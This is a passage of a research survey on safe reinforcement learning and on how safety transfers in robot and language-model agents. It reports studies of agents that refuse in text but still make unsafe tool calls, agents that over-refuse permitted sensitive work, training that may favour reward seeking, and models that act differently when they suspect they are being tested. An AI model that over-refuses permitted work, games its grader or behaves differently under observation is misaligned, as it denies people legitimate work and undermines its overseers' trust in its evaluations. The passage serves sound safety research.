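The theorem covers only risk handling. For risk avoidance, simple geometry suggests that the map from tasks to safe policies can be even steeper.

Suppose a drone starts 100 metres south of the centre of a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 30 metres, and its delivery address is 100 metres north of the centre. If the address moves from one metre west of the north-south line through the centre to one metre east of it, the direct heading changes by about half a degree. But the shortest safe route switches from the west side of the zone to the east, which changes the initial heading by about 35 degrees.

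Moving the two addresses closer together doesn't shrink this jump, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant. A learner that averages the two routes would fly straight at the hospital, even though both of the teacher's routes were safe.

This example supports the claim that safe policies can be hard to interpolate. It also suggests a solution. The no-fly zone is the same for both addresses, so an agent that knew where the zone was could plan a new route for each address instead of interpolating between old ones.

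### Learning a constraint shared by all tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If nobody has written this rule down, the robot has to learn it from an expert's behaviour.

The method assumes the robot knows the reward for each task, so the robot can compare what the expert did with what would have earned the most reward. If the expert repeatedly passes up a more rewarding action, that action is probably forbidden. For example, if a pilot always flies around the hospital when a straight route would be quicker, there is probably a reason to stay out of the area.

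With demonstrations of several tasks, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a candidate constraint, which gives every state and action a cost.
2. For each task, use constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward under this constraint.
3. Compare these policies with the expert's behaviour across all tasks, and choose a new constraint that penalizes the policies as much as possible relative to the expert.
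4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

For a new task, the agent runs constrained reinforcement learning again with the new reward and the learned constraint. The safe policy may still change sharply between similar tasks, but the agent no longer has to guess it from neighbouring tasks. This avoids the first step of the argument by Slutzky and colleagues, in which the learner has to fit the whole map from tasks to safe policies.

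A robot that learns safety constraints from demonstrations needs to see several tasks, because from only one it may infer that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, where each step inside a wall counted as a violation. From demonstrations of a single route, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the results didn't work either. When the algorithm learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the real maze, and its policies matched the expert in both reward and violations.

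The ten tasks in this test were the same ten that the expert had demonstrated, so the experiment did not measure transfer to an eleventh. For unseen tasks, the evidence is a theorem. Let $T$ be the horizon, and assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned constraint leads, with high probability, to policies for which

$$\text{expected extra cost}\le(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)T,\qquad \text{expected lost reward}\le 2\epsilon T,$$

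both relative to the expert. Here $\epsilon$ is the error from seeing a limited number of tasks, and $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks as the algorithm runs for longer. The number of tasks needed grows with $T^2/\epsilon^2$, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

The theorem also assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, that the expert is safe on average, and that at least one policy can satisfy each candidate. It does not account for errors from having too few demonstrations per task. Because the result is an average over tasks, it allows serious violations on a few of them, just as a limit on average cost allows a few very bad flights.

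To know that every task would be safe, the agent would have to recover the constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues show that this is possible under strict conditions. The expert must be optimal, its policies must be sufficiently different from one another, and each policy must get less reward than it could without the constraint. The agent also needs as many of these policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 400 in a grid with 100 cells and four actions. They argue that exact recovery is usually unnecessary, since the constraint only needs to be right where the agent's rewards might lead it.

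### Where a shared constraint is enough

The theorem and the shared constraint can both be right, because the two papers mostly address different kinds of safety. Kim and colleagues learn which states and actions to avoid, which matches risk avoidance. Slutzky and colleagues prove their theorem for risk handling, where the right response to a gust depends on what the task rewards. A single list of banned states can't specify how hard a drone should correct its course both when photographing a roof and when flying between buildings.

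They overlap in the experiment with the cubes. The quadcopter's student received its own state and the target position but no map of the cubes, so it had to learn their locations from the teacher's actions. The cubes never moved, so they were a shared constraint that an agent could learn once and apply to every target. The experiment had no safety filter with access to the cubes' positions, so its result shows a weakness of plain imitation and is weaker evidence about agents that handle safety separately.

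The same is true of several rules in the language-model experiment. A short program can check whether a phone number has ten digits, whatever the job. Judging whether an email address is genuine is harder to reduce to a rule, and Slutzky and colleagues give this kind of difficulty as a reason developers use imitation. They acknowledge that their study covers only imitation, and not other training methods such as learning through direct interaction with an environment.

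Robotics researchers are already building separate safety layers. *LEASH* (2026) presents one that works with nearly any robot agent based on a language model or similar system. The planner and three separate checks share one safety policy, so developers don't have to train safety into each model again. Six models had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92% on the paper's benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, which shows why such a layer is needed.

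A shared constraint also has exceptions that depend on the task. A drone delivering blood to the hospital has to enter the zone that every other drone must avoid. The designer could add the drone's authorization to the state and change the rule to "don't enter without permission". The constraint would then be the same for every task, but the agent would have to recognize valid permission, including forms that did not appear in training.

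*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested a version of this question with AI agents whose authority was limited. Agents trained only on the task did more authorized work in new scenarios but also committed more violations that worked to their advantage. Safety training reduced these violations and preserved much of the useful work. The benefit also carried over to different wordings and scopes of permission on 24 new tasks. When the permission expanded, the safety-trained agent used the wider permission and did almost as much real work as the agent trained only on the task.

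Safety transferred along with competence here, so safe behaviour does not always transfer poorly. The main new scenario changed the names, documents and tool commands but kept the meaning of authorization and the way resources behaved, which made it an easier test than a task with a different kind of rule.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that failures to transfer safety "can also reflect a fundamental property of safety itself", which allows for cases like this one. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. A constraint that stays the same for every task is arguably the simplest case. They also believe that more training on a subset of tasks will not be enough, but their experiments don't test this directly because they never vary only the number of training tasks. In the linear experiments, the robust student's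 error was lower with 64,000 training tasks than with 800, but the student trained on 64,000 tasks also received exact controllers instead of example actions.

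## Language-model agents and rules in new settings

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. The same rules should govern how a model uses tools that can send emails, move money or change medical records. Tool use tests generalization because developers still train and check safety mostly on written answers, as Gupta, Saha and colleagues point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026).

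Liu and colleagues found that agents trained in one domain often got worse in others. In the customer-records experiment by Slutzky and colleagues, a small model copied a rule-following teacher less accurately on new jobs. These results are reasons for doubt, but those models were learning new behaviour, whereas the model here already follows the rule in conversation.

### Refusing in words and refusing in action

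A chatbot can refuse a request by writing that it won't help. A model with tools can also write a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Other software then carries out the call. To refuse, the model must not write the harmful call, whatever else it writes.

Language models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text but still call a tool in response to it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. A user who read only the text would not have known that the model had acted.

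Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so the researchers also judged the answers that followed. On average across the models, 74.5% of the answers after a call were harmful. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers without a call were harmful because it used what it already knew. It was the third most harmful of the seven models when all answers were counted, though it would rank as the safest in a test that counted only harm after a tool call.

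Gupta and colleagues measured how often refusals carry over to actions with more serious consequences. Their test has 384 harmful requests across finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: a chat message, a job for a model with tools, and the same job with added pressure to comply. Twenty short programs check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or skipping a required approval.

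The five models refused 44–76% of the harmful requests in chat. The researchers then took only the requests that a model had refused and counted how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools. This way, a model that rarely refuses anything doesn't distort the comparison. The last column gives the same rate when the model's instructions included a safety reminder:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a request refused in chat | Same, with a safety reminder |
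|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat, but Qwen acted on refused requests more than twice as often as Llama. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since one of the two smallest models did best. Pressure to comply wasn't the main cause either, since it raised the rate to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but made no difference for Llama and Command R and slightly lowered the rate for Gemma.

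Command R's low violation rate is partly due to how rarely it used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The requests in the tool versions also ask the model to use particular tools, so the wording and the setting change together, and the study can't fully separate their effects. The study recorded the tool calls without carrying them out. All five models are open and much less capable than the strongest current models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest ones.

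### A weakened refusal signal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Gupta and colleagues looked for this direction in their five models by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far a new request's activations point in this direction.

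In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. A weak signal also helped predict an unsafe call in all five. When one run with an unsafe call was compared with one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model.

The model may fail to refuse because tools weaken the signal, but this seems to explain only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models. To test the explanation, the researchers reset the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

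For most of the prevented calls, the model made no call at all rather than a different one. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, a setting strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of calls on harmless requests. Weaker settings sometimes offered a better tradeoff, and one reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing its harmless tool use.

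The direction may not represent refusal in every model. Removing it should have made Qwen and Gemma refuse fewer harmful chat requests, but they refused more. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or other layers of the network, which a change to one number would miss.

### Context dilution

Using tools can also weaken a model's written refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A typical harmful request shows a photograph of a crime and asks how to commit a similar one. The models could answer directly or first use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. These tools can do no damage themselves, so the only possible harm is in the model's answer.

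On each of three sets of requests, all 11 models were more likely to fail to refuse when they had tools. The average failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. The increase was larger for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Agentic Vision, a commercial product with built-in tools, which failed 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

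Takehi and colleagues propose context dilution as one cause. A model's context is all the text and images it receives as input. At the start, the harmful request makes up most of the context. Each tool call adds more material, so by the time the model answers, the request may be a small, early part of a long context. The agent's own actions thus change its later inputs, as they did for the car that drifted towards the edge of the road.

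The researchers tested this in two ways. They first took the requests that a model had refused when it had no tools. When given tools, the model almost never failed on these requests if it made no tool calls, but it failed more often after one, two or three calls. This is weak evidence for dilution, because a model that has already started to go along with a request also has more reason to use its tools.

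The second test is more convincing. The researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. Every model they tested then refused more often, and the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. This remedy is easy to apply, but it leaves most of the failures.

The content of the tools' output mattered little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one, about 34%. This is consistent with the dilution explanation, since an unchanged image also lengthens the context.

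The models' attention may also shift from safety to describing what the tools found. Takehi and colleagues examined requests that a model refused both with and without tools. With tools, 52% of the refusals opened by describing the image, compared with about 19% without. The shift occurs even when the model refuses, but this doesn't show that the descriptions cause the failures.

### Known rules that an agent doesn't apply

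The remedy for an unsafe agent depends on why it failed. Some agents break a rule even though it is in their instructions and they have all the facts they need to follow it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. The agent's instructions require refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there.

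In tests with a shop and an airline, Sonnet 4.5 had a compliance score of 77.4% and GPT-5 had 83.7%. Kamath and colleagues then added a checker that works much like a safety filter:

1. A developer writes each rule as a formula about the order of tool calls and the contents of the records, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order".
2. When the model proposes a call, the checker adds it to the list of earlier calls and looks up any records it needs.
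3. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, works out whether the longer list would break a rule.
4. If it would, the checker rejects the call and the model has to generate another.

Both models then complied 100% of the time. The share of jobs they completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so the models evidently had the skill to do these extra jobs properly. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model or the job, but it covers only rules written as formulas, and only if the checker can look up the facts it needs.

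### Facts that an agent doesn't have

An agent can also break a rule because it can't see that the rule applies. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user asking an assistant to share a folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The assistant shares all three, although only managers and the personnel department may see the reference sheet. That restriction is in the company's records but not in anything the assistant reads.

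Nobody in this example is trying to cause harm. The assistant, like a drone with no wind sensor, receives the same information whether or not the sheet is restricted, so better reasoning wouldn't help much.

Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases with a hidden violation and 60 similar cases without one. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 90–98% of the cases that had one. The models were instructed to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations across all five models from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the rules added, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still couldn't see which files were restricted, so some of the improvement presumably came from general caution, which can also delay permitted work.

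The researchers then built a checker with access to the hidden facts. It holds a map of the company's people, documents and projects, with details such as who may see each document. For every proposed action, it makes a temporary copy of the map, applies the action to the copy and checks seven conditions. It also tracks what the agent has read. If the agent reads a confidential report and later emails a summary to an outside partner, the checker can block the email, even though the agent was allowed to read the report.

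The checker classified 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a simple filter that looked only for suspicious content, such as salaries or prices. But even with a complete map, the checker missed 37 of the 304 violations. Its seven conditions didn't cover most of these, and the others came from actions that the designers hadn't expected. A real company's map would also have gaps, so the checker would probably be less accurate there.

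### Permitted work that an agent refuses

An agent that reacts to how dangerous a job looks can go wrong in both directions. It may refuse a job that it has permission to do, and it may carry out a forbidden one that looks routine. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, separate these failures by writing four versions of each job. The tools and the basic steps stay the same, while the apparent risk and the permission change:

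| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Ordinary work; the agent should do it | Hidden violation; the agent should block it |
| **Looks risky** | Sensitive but permitted work; the agent should do it | Open violation; the agent should block it |

Often an agent can only find out whether it has permission by starting the job and checking the records. For example, deleting a set of accounts may be an attack or a scheduled clean-up. A good agent should therefore ignore alarming words and change its behaviour when it finds evidence about permission.

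Yang and colleagues tested 17 systems on 1,000 sets of four jobs. The two hard versions gave these results for some of them:

| System | Risky-looking authorized jobs completed | Routine-looking unauthorized jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

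GPT-5.5 almost never did anything forbidden, but it left more than 70% of the sensitive permitted work undone.

The two versions of Qwen suggest that lack of skill isn't the main reason jobs went unfinished, at least for that model, though it could explain some of them. The "uncensored" version, which refuses far less, completed 90% of the jobs, so the tasks can't have been far beyond the ordinary version. But the uncensored version also blocked only two thirds of the hidden violations. Making a model generally more or less willing to act changes both scores but doesn't teach it to recognize when it has permission.

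The software around the model also affects its caution. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorized jobs in Codex, a coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using its tools until the job is finished. It still blocked about 99% of the hidden violations in both.

Agents can sometimes improve at both completing authorized jobs and blocking unauthorized ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small additional model that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has found so far. Across ten systems, it raised the completion rate for authorized jobs that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and the blocking rate for unauthorized jobs that looked routine by an average of 5.4 points. Completion improved in all ten systems, but blocking got worse in two. The average gains on both measures suggest that the agents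 had often failed to use evidence they already had.

### Completion under policy

The customer-service and cockpit benchmarks counted a job as done only if the agent also broke no rules. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this kind of score completion under policy. For $N$ tasks, let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be the number of rules it breaks on the way. The score is

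$$\text{CuP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}[v_i=0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v_i=0]$ is 1 if the agent breaks no rules and 0 if it breaks any.

The benchmark has 375 tasks on three business websites, including GitLab, where programmers share code, and SuiteCRM, which stores customer records. The rules require the agent, for example, to ask before deleting a record, stay out of certain pages and avoid making up missing data. Company rules take priority over the user's wishes, which take priority over the task instructions.

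In the first results, which are now mainly of historical interest, three agents built on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. So nearly two in five completed tasks involved a violation. The number of rules that applied hardly affected the overall completion rate, but the rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with more than five.

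The gap between the two scores can also be misleading. WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, completed 12.8% of the tasks, and 10.3% without violating policy. About 80% of its completed tasks were therefore free of violations, the highest share of the three. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for GPT-5.4-mini on the GitLab and SuiteCRM tasks. The basic agent completed 17.5% of them, and 14.2% under policy. These scores aren't directly comparable with the first results, because agents in that evaluation had three attempts and were also tested on another website. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so the strongest current agents may do much better.

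Chen and colleagues raised the scores to 38.9% and 31.3% by letting the agent build a library of skills from earlier tasks. Each skill records what worked, what went wrong and which conditions must hold before the agent uses it, such as the user's consent. The share of completed tasks that were clean stayed at about 80% overall, but it rose from a quarter to three quarters in SuiteCRM and fell from 100% to 85% in GitLab as the agent completed many more tasks there.

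An agent can learn skills that break rules from its own successes, because a run can succeed despite a violation. A method that learned only from successful runs produced 16 skills, of which 12 broke the benchmark's rules. In Chen and colleagues' library, only one of 46 skills did. They warn that the recorded conditions can still fail to catch kinds of risk missing from the training runs.

### What training can change

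Training on written refusals can affect actions in some models. Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers, none of which involved tools. They then tested the models on different requests with the web tool. Three models used the tool for fewer harmful requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and still used it for at least 95% of harmless requests.

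The refusals didn't transfer cleanly in the other four models. One also called the tool less often for harmless requests, two stopped calling it for harmless requests altogether, and one produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so the results are early evidence that refusals can carry over but don't establish a reliable method.

What the training teaches may matter more than how closely it resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI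 systems behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The CoinRun agent suggests a possible explanation. A model trained on examples that closely resemble a test could learn either "behave well" or "behave well in situations like this one", because both fit the examples. Training examples that discuss reasons across many situations may make the narrower lesson less likely, because it no longer fits all of them. This is still a conjecture, because the audits found that the broader training carried over further but didn't establish what the model learned.

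More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some methods generalize, but it suggests their best result may be a promising exception rather than the usual outcome.

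Training in more varied situations, which developers use to prepare other agents for new winds and new patients, may have an unwelcome side effect in language models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, or working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

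A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training runs equally among ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100 runs, while a strategy that works in every environment can earn it in all 1,000. If the same 1,000 runs are spread over 100 environments, the narrow habit can earn reward in only ten, while the general strategy can still earn it in all of them.

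The same count also favours a general habit of following the rules, if that habit earns as much reward. Varied training alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns to follow rules or to please its grader. Developers would also need training situations where the two earn different rewards, such as ones where a more careful check catches a violation the grader would normally miss. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels created a similar difference in reward.

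Test results also predict a model's behavior in deployment less reliably when the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) raises this concern in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing

A guardrail is a safety filter around a language model that typically classifies each output as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses. A classifier trained on labelled examples may not recognize a new kind of hazard, and refusing to act isn't always safe. Prompts that let an agent quit share the second weakness. Stopping can be dangerous for a car on a freeway, and a purchasing agent that stops ordering stock may ruin its business.

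Pandya and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem about sequences of actions, as control theory does. Their guardrail checks whether the agent could still avoid disaster after taking an action. The filters for drones and cars do this with equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for an online business. The new guardrail instead uses the AI model's internal representation of the world and learns through reinforcement learning which situations lead to failure.

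Like the filters for drones and cars, the guardrail replaces a risky action with a safer one, so the agent can continue. For example, a shopping agent might try to spend nearly all of a small company's cash on a discounted order. The payment is allowed and looks harmless, but it would leave the company unable to pay next week's bills. A guardrail that predicts the consequences of a payment could reduce the order instead of blocking it.

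In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrail helped language-model agents avoid collisions and bankruptcy without making them worse at their tasks. It acts only on the agent's outputs, so developers can use the same guardrail with different models.

Like other filters that rely on learned predictions, this one has no guarantee over a declared set. Collisions and bankruptcies are easy to recognize once they happen, so it is possible to learn what leads to them. But sharing the restricted reference sheet with the new engineer would look like a success in the agent's own records, so a guardrail that relied on those records would have no error to correct.

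## Adapting, stopping and asking for help

Sometimes neither an agent's training nor its records determine the right action. The agent may still be able to adapt as it learns more, fall back on a cautious action, or ask a person for help. Plaut uses two thought experiments to explain why better training alone is not enough.

### The vase and "Heaven or Hell"

Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on work surfaces that held only mugs and ingredients, and in deployment it finds a vase on one. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. No learning method can work out which is right from those data alone, because they don't show what people want done with the vase. The robot has to find that out another way, for example by asking. Developers could add vases to the training, but the robot would have the same problem with the next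 unfamiliar object.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent knows its goal but must choose between two actions without knowing where each leads. One leads to a state that earns 1 point per step forever, and the other to a state that earns nothing forever. Nobody resets the agent afterwards. Over $T$ steps, the right choice earns $T$ points and a coin toss earns $T/2$ on average, so the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, grows in proportion to $T$. No rule does better than a coin toss in both possible worlds, because any rule that does better in one does worse in the other, where the outcomes are swapped.

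Trial and error can't be safe when a single mistake can be permanent, unless some further assumption holds about the agent or its environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) sorts earlier research by its assumptions. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets it or because it can always return to its earlier states. Some studies build this assumption into their definition of success by comparing the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent permanently stuck in a bad state is performing perfectly if no other action would earn more reward.

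A smaller group of studies gives the agent knowledge in advance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note that two such results require the agent to start with a policy that is safe by a margin, to be reset periodically, and to observe how severe its violations are. The alternative is to let the agent ask for help.

### Practising on a new task within a cost limit

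Constrained meta-learning adds a cost limit to meta-learning. The agent is allowed to exceed the limit while it trains in a simulator, but not when it practises on a new task in the real world. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. Its tasks can differ in transitions as well as rewards and costs, so a change in wind counts as a new task.

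In the simulator, the algorithm prepares a set of policies:

1. It samples tasks until nearly every task the agent could face is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one in the sample. Distance here means the largest difference in rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities.
2. For each task it keeps, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records the reward and cost to expect.
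3. It also learns one safe policy that meets the cost limit on all of these tasks, with a margin of at least $\xi$.

On the real task, it moves gradually from the safe policy to a better one:

4. It picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward, but begins by running only the safe policy.
5. It compares the average reward and cost with the predictions. If they differ by more than chance and the known errors can explain, it discards the candidate and returns to step 4.
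6. If they agree, it gives the candidate a larger share of the runs and checks again. It stops raising the share when the candidate has almost all of them.

The candidate's share of runs starts small enough that even a terrible candidate can't push the average cost over the limit. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the safe policy costs 1 point less than the limit, and total cost can be up to 10 points above or below the limit. The candidate then gets at most one run in 21 at first.

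This ensures safety on average across runs but not in every run, because the algorithm picks one policy at random at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. A drone could fly straight over the hospital on one flight in 21 and still satisfy the paper's definition of safe exploration.

The number of real-world samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy is, up to constants and logarithms,

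$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted loss of reward and $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases. The best comparable method without a training phase has $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\mathcal{C}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Training therefore helps most when the tasks resemble one another. If they vary widely in many ways, $\mathcal{C}$ can be so large that training offers little benefit.

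### Is there a policy that is safe for every task?

The method depends on the safe policy in step 3. Such a policy is easy to find for a delivery drone that only has to avoid a no-fly zone, since staying on the ground works for every address. It may be harder to find for insulin dosing, because too much insulin and too little are both harmful. A rule that doses low enough to be safe for the most sensitive patient might leave the least sensitive one with dangerously high glucose.

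Sometimes no such policy exists. Suppose a car is already moving and must keep left in one country and right in another, but its observations don't reveal which country it is in. Either side is wrong in one of the countries. The policies that Ni and Kamgarpour consider act on the current state alone, so the car can't use its memory of earlier road signs.

The proof also requires the sampled tasks to be very close together, with $(8L+18)\varepsilon\le\xi$, where $L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a safety margin $\xi$ of 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00065. Covering the range then takes about 770 tasks if they differ in one number between 0 and 1, and about 450 million if they differ in three such numbers.

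Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a grid of 49 cells where the agent's moves sometimes go in a random direction. The best route is a short cut between unsafe cells when there is little randomness, and a detour along the edge when there is more. A policy that is safe at the highest level of randomness is also safe at every lower level, so the assumption held by design. Their method and three others all stayed within the safety limit across ten new levels of randomness, and theirs had about half the regret of the next best. The new levels came from the training distribution, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it.

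### Adjusting a shield during a run

An ordinary safety filter has a fixed model of how actions change the state, so its guarantee lapses when the road is more slippery than the designer declared. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let the filter revise its model as the agent moves. The predicted next state is a weighted sum,

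$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. The functions $g_i$ come from earlier training and stay fixed. During a run, the agent adjusts only the weights $b_i$ to fit its recent experience, which is fast enough to do while driving. The policy receives the weights too, so it can also adapt.

When a hazard is near, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a safety allowance from the predicted distance to the hazard and picks one of the actions with the most room left. If none is safe, it takes the least bad one. The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. In the basic version, with 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the allowance is the second largest error.

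If the prediction error exceeds the allowance with probability at most $\delta$, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield has no safe action to choose. With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, the bound is 6.9%. Even if a safe action always exists, it allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps.

The tests used simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. Hidden parameters such as mass and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The tests used values outside that range, as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and added extra obstacles. The shield, combined with training that discouraged risky actions, consistently balanced reward and safety well. Six other algorithms generally did worse, even though they received the true values of the hidden parameters.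 The method increased running time by 5% to 45%.

An adaptive shield can learn only from what the agent has already done. For example, if a vehicle has driven onto a wet road but hasn't braked yet, its recent data contain little evidence of how well it can brake there. The shield's model may therefore still predict a dry-road stopping distance when the first obstacle appears. A gentle test of the brakes would help, but the shield has no mechanism for triggering one.

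### Gathering information on purpose

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that does run such tests. It keeps a set of possible models of the environment, all consistent with what it knows so far. Before each run, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. First, the policy's expected cost must stay below the limit, with a margin, in every model. Second, the run must be informative enough. This second condition affects the choice only when the agent would learn too little from the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. When no safe policy is informative enough, the agent stops exploring.

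The guarantee holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, it takes about 300 samples to be 95% sure of having one. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about three million. In practice, far fewer samples were enough.

Another test of the method used a remote-controlled race car that had to get past a pile of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recordings of real driving, then improved its reward while staying within the cost limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher collision costs. This is better evidence than simulation, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it, because the car used neural networks and the proof assumes Gaussian process models.

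The method has to start from a policy that is safe in every model the agent initially considers possible, much like the safe policy of Ni and Kamgarpour. The method limits expected cost, and someone has to return the car to the start after each run. The theory guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A drone with a safe route west of the hospital may never find a better one to the east if every gradual change between them passes through the no-fly zone.

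### Learning from a mentor

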